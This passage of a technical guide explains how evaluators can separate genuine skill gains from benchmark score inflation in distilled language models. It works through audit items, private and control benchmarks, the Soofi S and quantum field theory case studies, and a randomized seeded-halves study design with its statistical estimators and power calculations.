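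Wise used the excluded pupils' results on the state test, KIRIS, to estimate how excluding them affected the gain. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports the conclusion that the gain was as large as first thought. Although KIRIS was the test under audit, Wise used it to compare pupils within one year, so inflation from year to year matters much less. The result suggests that at least some of Kentucky's improvement in reading was general.

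Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with models. If an evaluator leaves out answers that hit a length limit, and distillation has taught the student to write longer answers, the audit score covers a different and probably easier set of questions after training than before.

### Audit items inside the test

Separate audits are expensive and often come years late. Koretz and Béguin's 2010 proposal, the self-monitoring assessment, builds the audit into the test. Most items follow the usual pattern, and some measure the same content without the features that coaching exploits. The test's users then compute

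discrepancy = gain on routine items − gain on audit items

For the pupils in Massachusetts who had learned the ratio 3:4:5, a routine item might give a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8. An audit item might use 2 and 5, so that pupils need the theorem to find the third side, √29. Similarly, MuSR's makers could include murder mysteries in which the innocent suspect has a means, a motive and an opportunity but also an alibi. A student model that only checks for the first three would get these wrong. Such mysteries may be harder for every model, which is why the formula compares gains instead of scores.

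Because the test taker answers both kinds of item in one sitting, differences in effort, software or excluded cases can't easily explain a gap between the two scores. The main weakness is that each audit item detects only the habit its writer thought of. The items also lose their value once teachers or developers know the new pattern, so the test's makers have to keep writing new ones.

Discrepancies are also harder to detect in language models than in school systems. Thousands of pupils answer each item in a school system, so even a few audit items give a precise average for that set. An evaluator of one student model can average only over the items. With 150 routine and 50 audit items, scores near 50 per cent, and answers before and after training that correlate at 0.5, the discrepancy between the gains on the two sets has a standard error of about 8 points. It would have to reach 16 points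 to be statistically significant.

### Private, new and control benchmarks

Evaluators of language models use three substitutes for a national test, and each protects against a different problem.

| Audit | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Private benchmark | Training on its published questions | The same format as the original benchmark; questions sent to a commercial model |
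| Items written after training ended | Training on these items, by student or teacher | Old problems in new words; the same format |
| Control benchmark with another format | Habits that help only on the original benchmark | Leaks, because most control benchmarks are public |

To count as written after training, items must postdate the last training stage of both the student and its teacher. A test can be new and secret without being an audit test. For example, a secret set of four-option science questions in GPQA's style is only a parallel form.

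An evaluator also has to run the audit with suitable settings. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports that Soofi S first scored 9.8 per cent on Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, when its answers were cut off at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens. It scored 79.4 per cent once the blank-line cutoff was removed and the limit was raised to 4,096 tokens. If the evaluator uses suitable settings for the benchmark but bad ones for the audit, a real gain can look like pure inflation. The parallel form guarded against this kind of error in the 1991 school study, and fresh items in the benchmark's format can do the same for a model if the evaluator runs them with the audit's settings.

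### Quantum field theory on public and private problems

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, used a private benchmark to test whether leaks explained their results. Their student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already distilled from a stronger one. They trained it on about 1,000 easy quantum field theory problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each problem it answered correctly. Another copy learned from correct worked answers by a teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that were correct.

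| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Teacher's worked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic problems, easy | 39.4 | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Held-out synthetic problems, medium | 26.7 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Textbook and course problems (public) | 8.8 | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Problems from online physics manuscripts (public) | 19.1 | 25.0 | 19.5 |
| TPBench, theoretical physics (private) | 25.7 | 31.4 | 29.0 |

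The researchers adapted the two public sets from books, courses and manuscripts that may have been in the student's pretraining data. Gemini may also have trained on these sources and reproduced some of their content in the synthetic problems. TPBench could not have leaked in either way, because people wrote its problems and kept them private. If leaks had caused the improvement from reinforcement learning, it should have been larger on the public sets, but scores rose by 5.6 and 5.9 points on those sets and by 5.7 points on TPBench.

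The gain on the manuscript problems exceeds the gain on TPBench by only 0.2 points, but this estimate is imprecise. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for each score on the public sets and 1.5 for TPBench. The 95 per cent interval for the difference therefore runs from −4.3 to 4.7 points, so a leak could in principle account for most of the 5.9-point gain. Even that interval is too narrow, because the researchers measured only how scores vary between repeated attempts at the same problems, not the effect of choosing different problems.

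Equal gains in points also don't mean equal gains in ability when the starting scores differ. If all problems within a set were equally hard, the gains in ability under the Rasch model would be 0.56 for the textbook problems, 0.35 for the manuscripts and 0.28 for TPBench. A leak could produce that order, but so could the training topic, because the textbook problems are all about quantum field theory and the other two sets cover a wider range of topics.

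The training method is a better reason to doubt a leak. Anything the student memorised in pretraining was there before the new training, so it counts towards both scores. Reinforcement learning gave the student only the problem statements, not Gemini's solutions, so little leaked content could have reached it this way. The similar gains are consistent with this.

The copy that learned from worked answers is more relevant to distillation. It gained more than the other copy on the held-out easy problems (19.0 points against 14.7), but only 1.3, 0.4 and 3.3 points on the three human-written sets. The other copy improved on all three sets, so they weren't too hard to show progress. If the 19-point gain had carried over at the other copy's rate, it would have been about 7 points on each set. Most of the gain was therefore probably specific to synthetic problems, even though the copy had trained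 on none of the test problems.

The student may have picked up some of its habits from the teacher's style. Its reasoning grew longer, mainly on problems it got wrong, and it corrected itself less often. But training on worked answers doesn't always transfer this badly, since students trained on the medium problems, or on all three difficulty levels, improved more on the human-written sets.

A parallel form isn't enough, because it can share the training problems' flaws. Gemini added notes on notation to each held-out synthetic problem, and some of them gave away much of the solution. After the researchers corrected the notes, the score of the copy trained by reinforcement learning fell from about 60 to 54 per cent. The training problems had the same flaw because the same model had written both sets, but TPBench didn't have it.

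### Soofi S and a model with the same architecture

Soofi S uses the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged, so differences between the two models come from their training. This makes Nemotron a useful reference for auditing Soofi S, which was also trained on a great deal of text generated by other models.

The leaked GPQA questions are a test case. The Decoder's first report on the model, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nemotron on GPQA Diamond. The lead was only 1.1 points (75.9 against 74.8) on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge, a grade-school science test. On MMLU-Pro, which covers science among other subjects, Soofi S was 0.2 points behind. These tests are all easier than GPQA, so they might not have shown a real advantage in advanced science. Still, the much larger lead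 on GPQA was a reason to look for a leak before anyone had found one. The training curves, which followed only Soofi S, gave no such warning.

The programming results are harder to interpret. LBPP is a set of about 160 Python problems that are newer and harder than those in HumanEval and MBPP, and its developers describe it as contamination-aware.

| Benchmark | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Difference |
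|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 72.2 | +1.6 |
| MBPP | 70.2 | 67.5 | +2.7 |
| LBPP | 31.0 | 38.1 | −7.1 |
| HumanEval in German | 65.5 | 68.8 | −3.3 |
| MBPP in German | 84.2 | 79.9 | +4.3 |

Soofi S is ahead on the two old benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and behind on the one with the best protection against leaks. Inflated scores on the old benchmarks would produce this pattern. QA-base, the collection of paraphrased training splits, is a possible source of inflation, since MBPP has a training split. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that the lead on HumanEval and MBPP is no evidence that Soofi S is better at programming. The stronger conclusion that its scores are inflated would require ruling out several other explanations.

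One possible explanation is chance. HumanEval has 164 problems and MBPP's test split has 500. If the two models' answers correlate at 0.5, the lead on HumanEval is less than half a standard error and the lead on MBPP is a little over one. The reversal, from 2 points ahead on average to 7 behind, is about 9 points with a standard error of 4. That would be suggestive if LBPP had been the only comparison, but the developers compared the models on more than 25 benchmarks, so we should expect a few odd results.

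Nemotron may also be unusually good at LBPP. The report gives HumanEval, MBPP and LBPP scores for eight other models, including Nemotron. A straight line fitted to those eight, using the average of HumanEval and MBPP to predict LBPP, predicts about 36 per cent on LBPP for Soofi S. Soofi S actually scored 5 points lower, about one standard error of the prediction. Nemotron scored 4 points above the line, so its high score contributes nearly as much to the gap between the two models as Soofi S's low score.

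The models could also differ in real skill. The consortium used more German and less code instruction data than Nemotron's developers did, which might matter most on harder problems. Nemotron is also an imperfect reference, because NVIDIA used synthetic data seeded from benchmarks too, which may have inflated its scores on the older tests. LBPP has been public long enough that either model could have trained on it. The two models share an architecture, but their training data differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the benchmark-like data.

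After the GPQA leak became known, Ellamind, a member of the consortium, tested Soofi S on its own withheld data, which the model can't have seen in training. The Decoder reports that this confirmed the results but gives no figures. The check makes leaked answers a less likely explanation for the overall scores. Published figures would make it more convincing, and so would an outside evaluator, since people from Ellamind helped build the model. If the withheld questions resemble the public benchmarks in format, the check also can't rule out benchmark-specific gain.

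### When an audit misleads

An audit test may measure a different skill from the benchmark. LBPP may test careful handling of long specifications while HumanEval tests knowledge of standard routines, and a student could improve at one without the other. Zhang and colleagues found that untuned models ranked quite differently even on two mathematics benchmarks. To reduce this risk, evaluators can choose an audit test on which clean reference models rank much as they do on the benchmark. They can also include a student known to have learned the skill and check whether its audit score rises. In the quantum field theory study, the copy trained by reinforcement learning happened to serve this purpose. Using several audit tests also helps, because they are unlikely to share the same quirks.

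A student may also score too close to chance or to the maximum for a gain to show, as with Olmo on TrueDetective. Woodward and colleagues had a third synthetic set of hard problems, but both copies scored about 1 per cent or less on it after training, so those results give almost no evidence about transfer. Evaluators can avoid this by testing the student before training and discarding any audit on which it starts near chance or the maximum. They should also calculate the rise they would expect if the whole gain carried over. If that rise is smaller than two standard errors, a flat result is uninformative.

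Leaks are the most awkward problem, because a teacher that has trained on one public benchmark has probably trained on others. A student might improve on both the benchmark and the audit by memorizing answers to each. Evaluators can reduce this risk by searching the training data for the audit items as well as the benchmark items, and by running a private audit on their own machines.

A mismatched or badly scaled audit usually hides a real gain, while a leaked audit, or one that shares the benchmark's format, makes inflation look like skill. A flat score is therefore good evidence of inflation only if the audit has detected a comparable gain in another model. A rising score is good evidence of skill only if the audit hasn't leaked and its format differs from the benchmark's.

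### Whether private benchmarks last longer

A private audit is useful only while scores on it still mean something. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks in how saturated they were. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level reached and can't be reliably told apart. Their index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth best s₅:

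R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the difference. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers count as high saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that secrecy alone doesn't keep a benchmark useful, because developers can train towards a known format without seeing the questions. This is plausible and fits the experiments in which students improved on questions they had never seen. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and 4 chosen at random would all be below the 0.7 line about 6 per cent of the time. So even if no private benchmark had been highly saturated, the difference in saturation rates would have missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The study found no sign of a difference, but it can't show that private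 benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

The index also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a test with n items had only √n. If the best model scores 90 per cent on 1,000 items and the fifth best scores 87, the index is 0.87, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.01. When they tried the ordinary version, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated is partly built into the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower index.

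Saturation is also different from score inflation. The best models may all score near the top of a private benchmark because they have mastered the skill, which the researchers accept as a good outcome. Even when the benchmark saturates, private questions still prevent a student model from gaining by memorising published answers. But a private benchmark that developers can imitate needs new kinds of question from time to time.

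An evaluator choosing an audit test for a small distilled student should look at the scores of models about as strong as the student. Whether the leading models have saturated the test hardly matters.

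## A study design that separates the three gains

Searches, leak detectors, parallel forms and audit tests help an evaluator reconstruct what happened in a student's training after the fact. A developer who controls the training can instead randomly choose which benchmark items to expose the student to, and then measure the effect.

### Random halves and matched students

The design has five steps:

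1. Group benchmark items that share a fact, passage or template. Pair groups of similar topic and difficulty, then toss a coin to send one of each pair to half A and the other to half B.
2. Prepare a clean training set and make two seeded copies of it. In one copy, replace some of the examples with material built from half A. In the other, replace the same examples with material built from half B.
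3. Train students from the same starting model on each of the three sets, with the same settings, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Prepare a parallel form of newly written questions and an audit test in a different format.
5. Give every student both halves, the parallel form and the audit test, with the same prompts, length limits and scoring.

The examples that the seeded material replaces need as much care as the seeded material. If the replaced examples are everyday chat and the seeded examples are science problems with long worked answers, the seeded students also get more science and reasoning practice than the clean students. To keep quality equal, the developer can fill those places in the clean set with problems on the same subject, answered by the same teacher at about the same length.

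The choice of clean data also determines what the study measures. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* compared benchmark duplicates with general instruction data. If the clean set instead contained new questions in the benchmark's style, most of the benchmark-specific gain would cancel out, and the comparison would show only what the benchmark items added. All the students share a teacher, so the teacher's general influence cancels out too, and measuring it requires a clean-teacher control.

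*LeakScale* tested the crossed part of this design, in which each half is exposed for one student and secure for another. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks offered four possible values, and only a private register determined which was correct, so skill could not help. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25 per cent. Gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after the researchers renamed the tables and data fields. These gains are item-specific by construction, so the experiment shows that the design can detect memorised answers, but it wasn't built to measure the other two gains.

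### The three estimators

Let S_A(T) be the average score on test T of the students seeded with half A, S_B(T) the average for those seeded with half B, and S_0(T) the average for the clean students. Then

G_exposed = ½ [S_A(A) − S_0(A) + S_B(B) − S_0(B)]

G_secure = ½ [S_A(B) − S_0(B) + S_B(A) − S_0(A)]

G_other = ½ [S_A(audit) + S_B(audit)] − S_0(audit)

As before, the item-specific gain is G_exposed − G_secure, the benchmark-specific gain is G_secure − G_other, and the general gain is G_other. In the item-specific gain, the clean students' scores cancel:

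item-specific gain = ½ [S_A(A) − S_B(A) + S_B(B) − S_A(B)]

This compares each item's score among students that were exposed to it with its score among students that weren't, so it doesn't matter if one half is harder than the other. Measuring the other two gains still requires the clean students.

Vaccine trials have the same structure, because vaccinating some people can protect their neighbours. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) defines the indirect effect by comparing unvaccinated people in a partly vaccinated community with people in a community without vaccination. If students are the communities and items are the people, G_secure is the indirect effect. The item-specific gain corresponds to the direct effect, which compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same community.

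Halloran treats the community as the unit of inference, so a vaccine trial needs several communities. A distillation study likewise needs several training runs, however many benchmark items it has. Vaccine effects also depend on the vaccination programme. Similarly, seeding half of a benchmark may teach a student more about the remaining items than seeding a tenth of it, so the estimates apply only to the share, dose and form of seeding that the developer tried.

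### What the estimates assume

Random assignment deals with differences between the halves, but the design also relies on four assumptions:

- The seeded and clean training sets differ only in the seeding.
- The seeded material doesn't reveal secure items. A teacher that has memorised the benchmark might reproduce an item from half B while writing about half A. The parallel form provides a check, because its gain should match G_secure after equating.
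- The starting model hasn't met the items. If it has, the study measures only the effect of further exposure, as with ZebraLogic and Olmo.
- The audit test measures the same skill, hasn't leaked and can register a gain, and a point on it represents about as much ability as a point on the benchmark.

### A worked example

Suppose the two halves of a benchmark, the parallel form and the audit test each have 500 questions. The developer trains three students, one on each training set, and does this five times. The table shows invented average scores in per cent.

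| Students | Half A | Half B | Parallel form | Audit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42 | 40 | 41 | 35 |
| Seeded with half A | 60 | 51 | 51 | 39 |
| Seeded with half B | 51 | 58 | 50 | 39 |

The gains are

G_exposed = ½ [(60 − 42) + (58 − 40)] = 18

G_secure = ½ [(51 − 40) + (51 − 42)] = 10

G_other = 39 − 35 = 4

The gain on the parallel form is 9.5 points, close to the 10-point gain on the secure items, so there is no sign that the secure items leaked.

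The errors come from the choice of items and from the training runs. To estimate the error from the items, the developer averages each item's scores over the runs and calculates the difference between the groups of students for every item. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error is then 40/√1,000, or 1.3 points, for the item-specific gain and for G_secure, and 40/√500, or 1.8 points, for G_other. The benchmark-specific gain uses both G_secure and G_other, so its standard error is √(1.3² + 1.8²), or 2.2 points.

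To estimate the error from training runs, the developer calculates the three gains separately in each of the five sets. Suppose the standard deviations across the sets are 2.0 points for the item-specific gain, 3.5 for the benchmark-specific gain and 3.0 for the general gain. Dividing each by √5 gives the training-run errors in the table. The combined error for each gain is the square root of the sum of its two squared errors.

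| Gain | Estimate | Error from items | Error from runs | Combined error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | 8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 to 11.0 |
| Benchmark-specific | 6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 11.3 |
| General | 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | −0.4 to 8.4 |

On average, the seeded students gained 14 points on the whole benchmark, of which an estimated 10 are score inflation. The item-specific gain is clear, but the benchmark-specific gain is borderline because an interval based on five runs should be slightly wider than this one. Even with 15 students and 1,000 items, the developer can't rule out that the general gain is zero.

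### From result patterns to conclusions

The table compares seeded students with clean ones. "Flat" means the confidence interval excludes any gain large enough to matter, so a nonsignificant result isn't necessarily flat.

| Exposed items | Secure items | Parallel form | Audit test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Item-specific gain |
| Up | Up equally | Up equally | Flat | Benchmark-specific gain, if the audit has detected a similar gain in another model; otherwise ambiguous |
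| Up | Up equally | Up equally | Up equally | General gain, unless the audit shares the benchmark's format or has leaked |
| Up most | Up less | Up less | Up least | All three gains, in the proportions the estimators give |
| Up | Down | Down | Flat | Memorised items, with harm to performance on similar ones |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Ambiguous: the secure items may have leaked, or the parallel form may be too hard |
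| Up | Flat | Flat | Up | Ambiguous: the audit may have leaked, or it may share content with the exposed items |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Ambiguous: the seeding may have no effect, the dose may be too low, or the starting model may already know the items |

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, the results for the murder mysteries were closest to the second row, and those for the reworded programming exercises were closest to the third. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found a pattern closer to the first row. They pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on text that included each test item a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), and trained matching models without the added items. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on items from three benchmarks.

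Items that never appeared in the training text mostly showed no gain, and on WinoGrande accuracy on them fell (fifth row). The researchers suggest that pretraining on a handful of test items leads only to memorisation. The test items used in pretraining also came without a teacher's worked solutions, which may be why the students in the murder mystery experiment learned more about the secure half.

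Randomly varying the number of copies of each item in the seeded half is useful because it lets a developer estimate how the gain grows with exposure, without additional training runs. But fewer items receive each number of copies, so each estimate has a larger error.

### How many items the study needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between two halves of n items each, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If a student gets a share p of the items right, the smallest gap the study can reliably detect is

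gap = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance. With 99 items in each half, as in GPQA Diamond, and 50 per cent correct, the gap is 20 points. A 5-point gap needs about 1,570 items per half.

These figures are for one student's scores on the two halves. They also apply to the difference between two gains, each measured from a clean student to a seeded one, if the two students' answers correlate at 0.5. The crossed design needs fewer items because it compares the two students on the same item. With the same correlation, 198 items are enough to detect an item-specific gain of 10 points, and a 5-point gain needs about 785 items in total instead of 3,140. The software library in *evalci* (2026) can do power calculations like these, with a simulation for models whose answers are correlated.

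Comparing students item by item removes the noise from differences in difficulty that affect both students. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. If the evaluator compares only overall scores, two models near 50 per cent must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the answers by problem or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true difference must be about 1.4 times these thresholds. Pairing can't remove the noise in comparisons between the benchmark and the audit test, because they have different questions.

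Averaging several answers to each question reduces the effect of luck on the score, with diminishing returns. Miller considers a test of 198 questions on which each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances. The smallest detectable difference is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 with ten. (Miller's published figures, 13.2 and 7.5, use 1/9 for a variance that should be 1/12 under these assumptions.) Even with unlimited answers it would be 5.7 points, because the test has only 198 questions.

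Repeated answers also can't show how a student would have turned out in another training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), most of the noise came from sampling the answers, but drawing more answers would not reduce the part due to training. If runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two recipes takes about six runs of each, even on a test with unlimited questions.

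An average over runs can also mislead. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a recipe whose runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, so that almost no run achieved the average score. The developer should therefore publish every run's score. Adding runs doesn't show whether the result would hold for another model or benchmark, because all the runs share a starting model and a set of items.

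### What an evaluator can conclude with less access

Few outsiders can retrain a student. The table shows how much of the design remains without that option.

| Access | Strongest conclusion | Claim to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and saved versions of the model, but no retraining | The student gained more on exposed items than on comparable secure ones | That seeding caused the whole difference, or what the student would have scored without it |
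| Weights only | The student beats its starting model on new questions and on an audit test, even after both get the same practice | Which items the student met, or how much of its improvement came from seeding |
| Answers only | The student reaches a certain level on new questions and on an audit test, and its published score is or isn't higher than that level predicts | How much the student gained in training, or why |

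With training data, an evaluator can still compare the gains on exposed and secure items. If scores rose during distillation from 45 to 63 per cent on the exposed items and from 35 to 45 per cent on the secure ones, the gains differ by 8 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes a constant gap in difficulty between the two groups. As *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains, it assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the exposure. The evaluator can check whether they improved at the same rate in versions of the model saved before the exposure began, but can't be sure that they would have continued to.

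Comparisons without retraining also need enough items in each group. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tried to estimate the effect of contamination this way and left out benchmarks with too few clean or contaminated items. For each remaining benchmark, it chose the overlap threshold that gave the largest significant gain, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Even so, it found almost no effect on Natural Questions, where it classed 52 per cent of the items as contaminated. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls its own analysis of this kind "fundamentally correlational" and notes that a causal answer would require expensive retraining.

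An evaluator who has only the weights can train the student and its starting model on the same practice questions before testing them. To check that their version of this method doesn't simply fit the questions it uses, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, and the models scored almost as well on the other half. The evaluator should still test on new questions, since practice doesn't erase memorised answers. Membership inference may add evidence of a leak, but Wei and colleagues found that it works better the more often an item appeared in training, so it can easily miss light exposure.

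An evaluator with the weights could also run the random-halves experiment on the released student. This would measure the effect of new exposure, not of any exposure during the original training. A small effect would be ambiguous, because the student might already know the items or might learn little from the new exposure.

An evaluator who has only the student's answers can compare the student with reference models on the old benchmark, a parallel form and an audit test. If the student's score drops more than theirs from the old benchmark to the parallel form, that is evidence of item-specific inflation. If the company also provides the starting model, the evaluator can measure the gain on each test but still can't attribute it to seeding.
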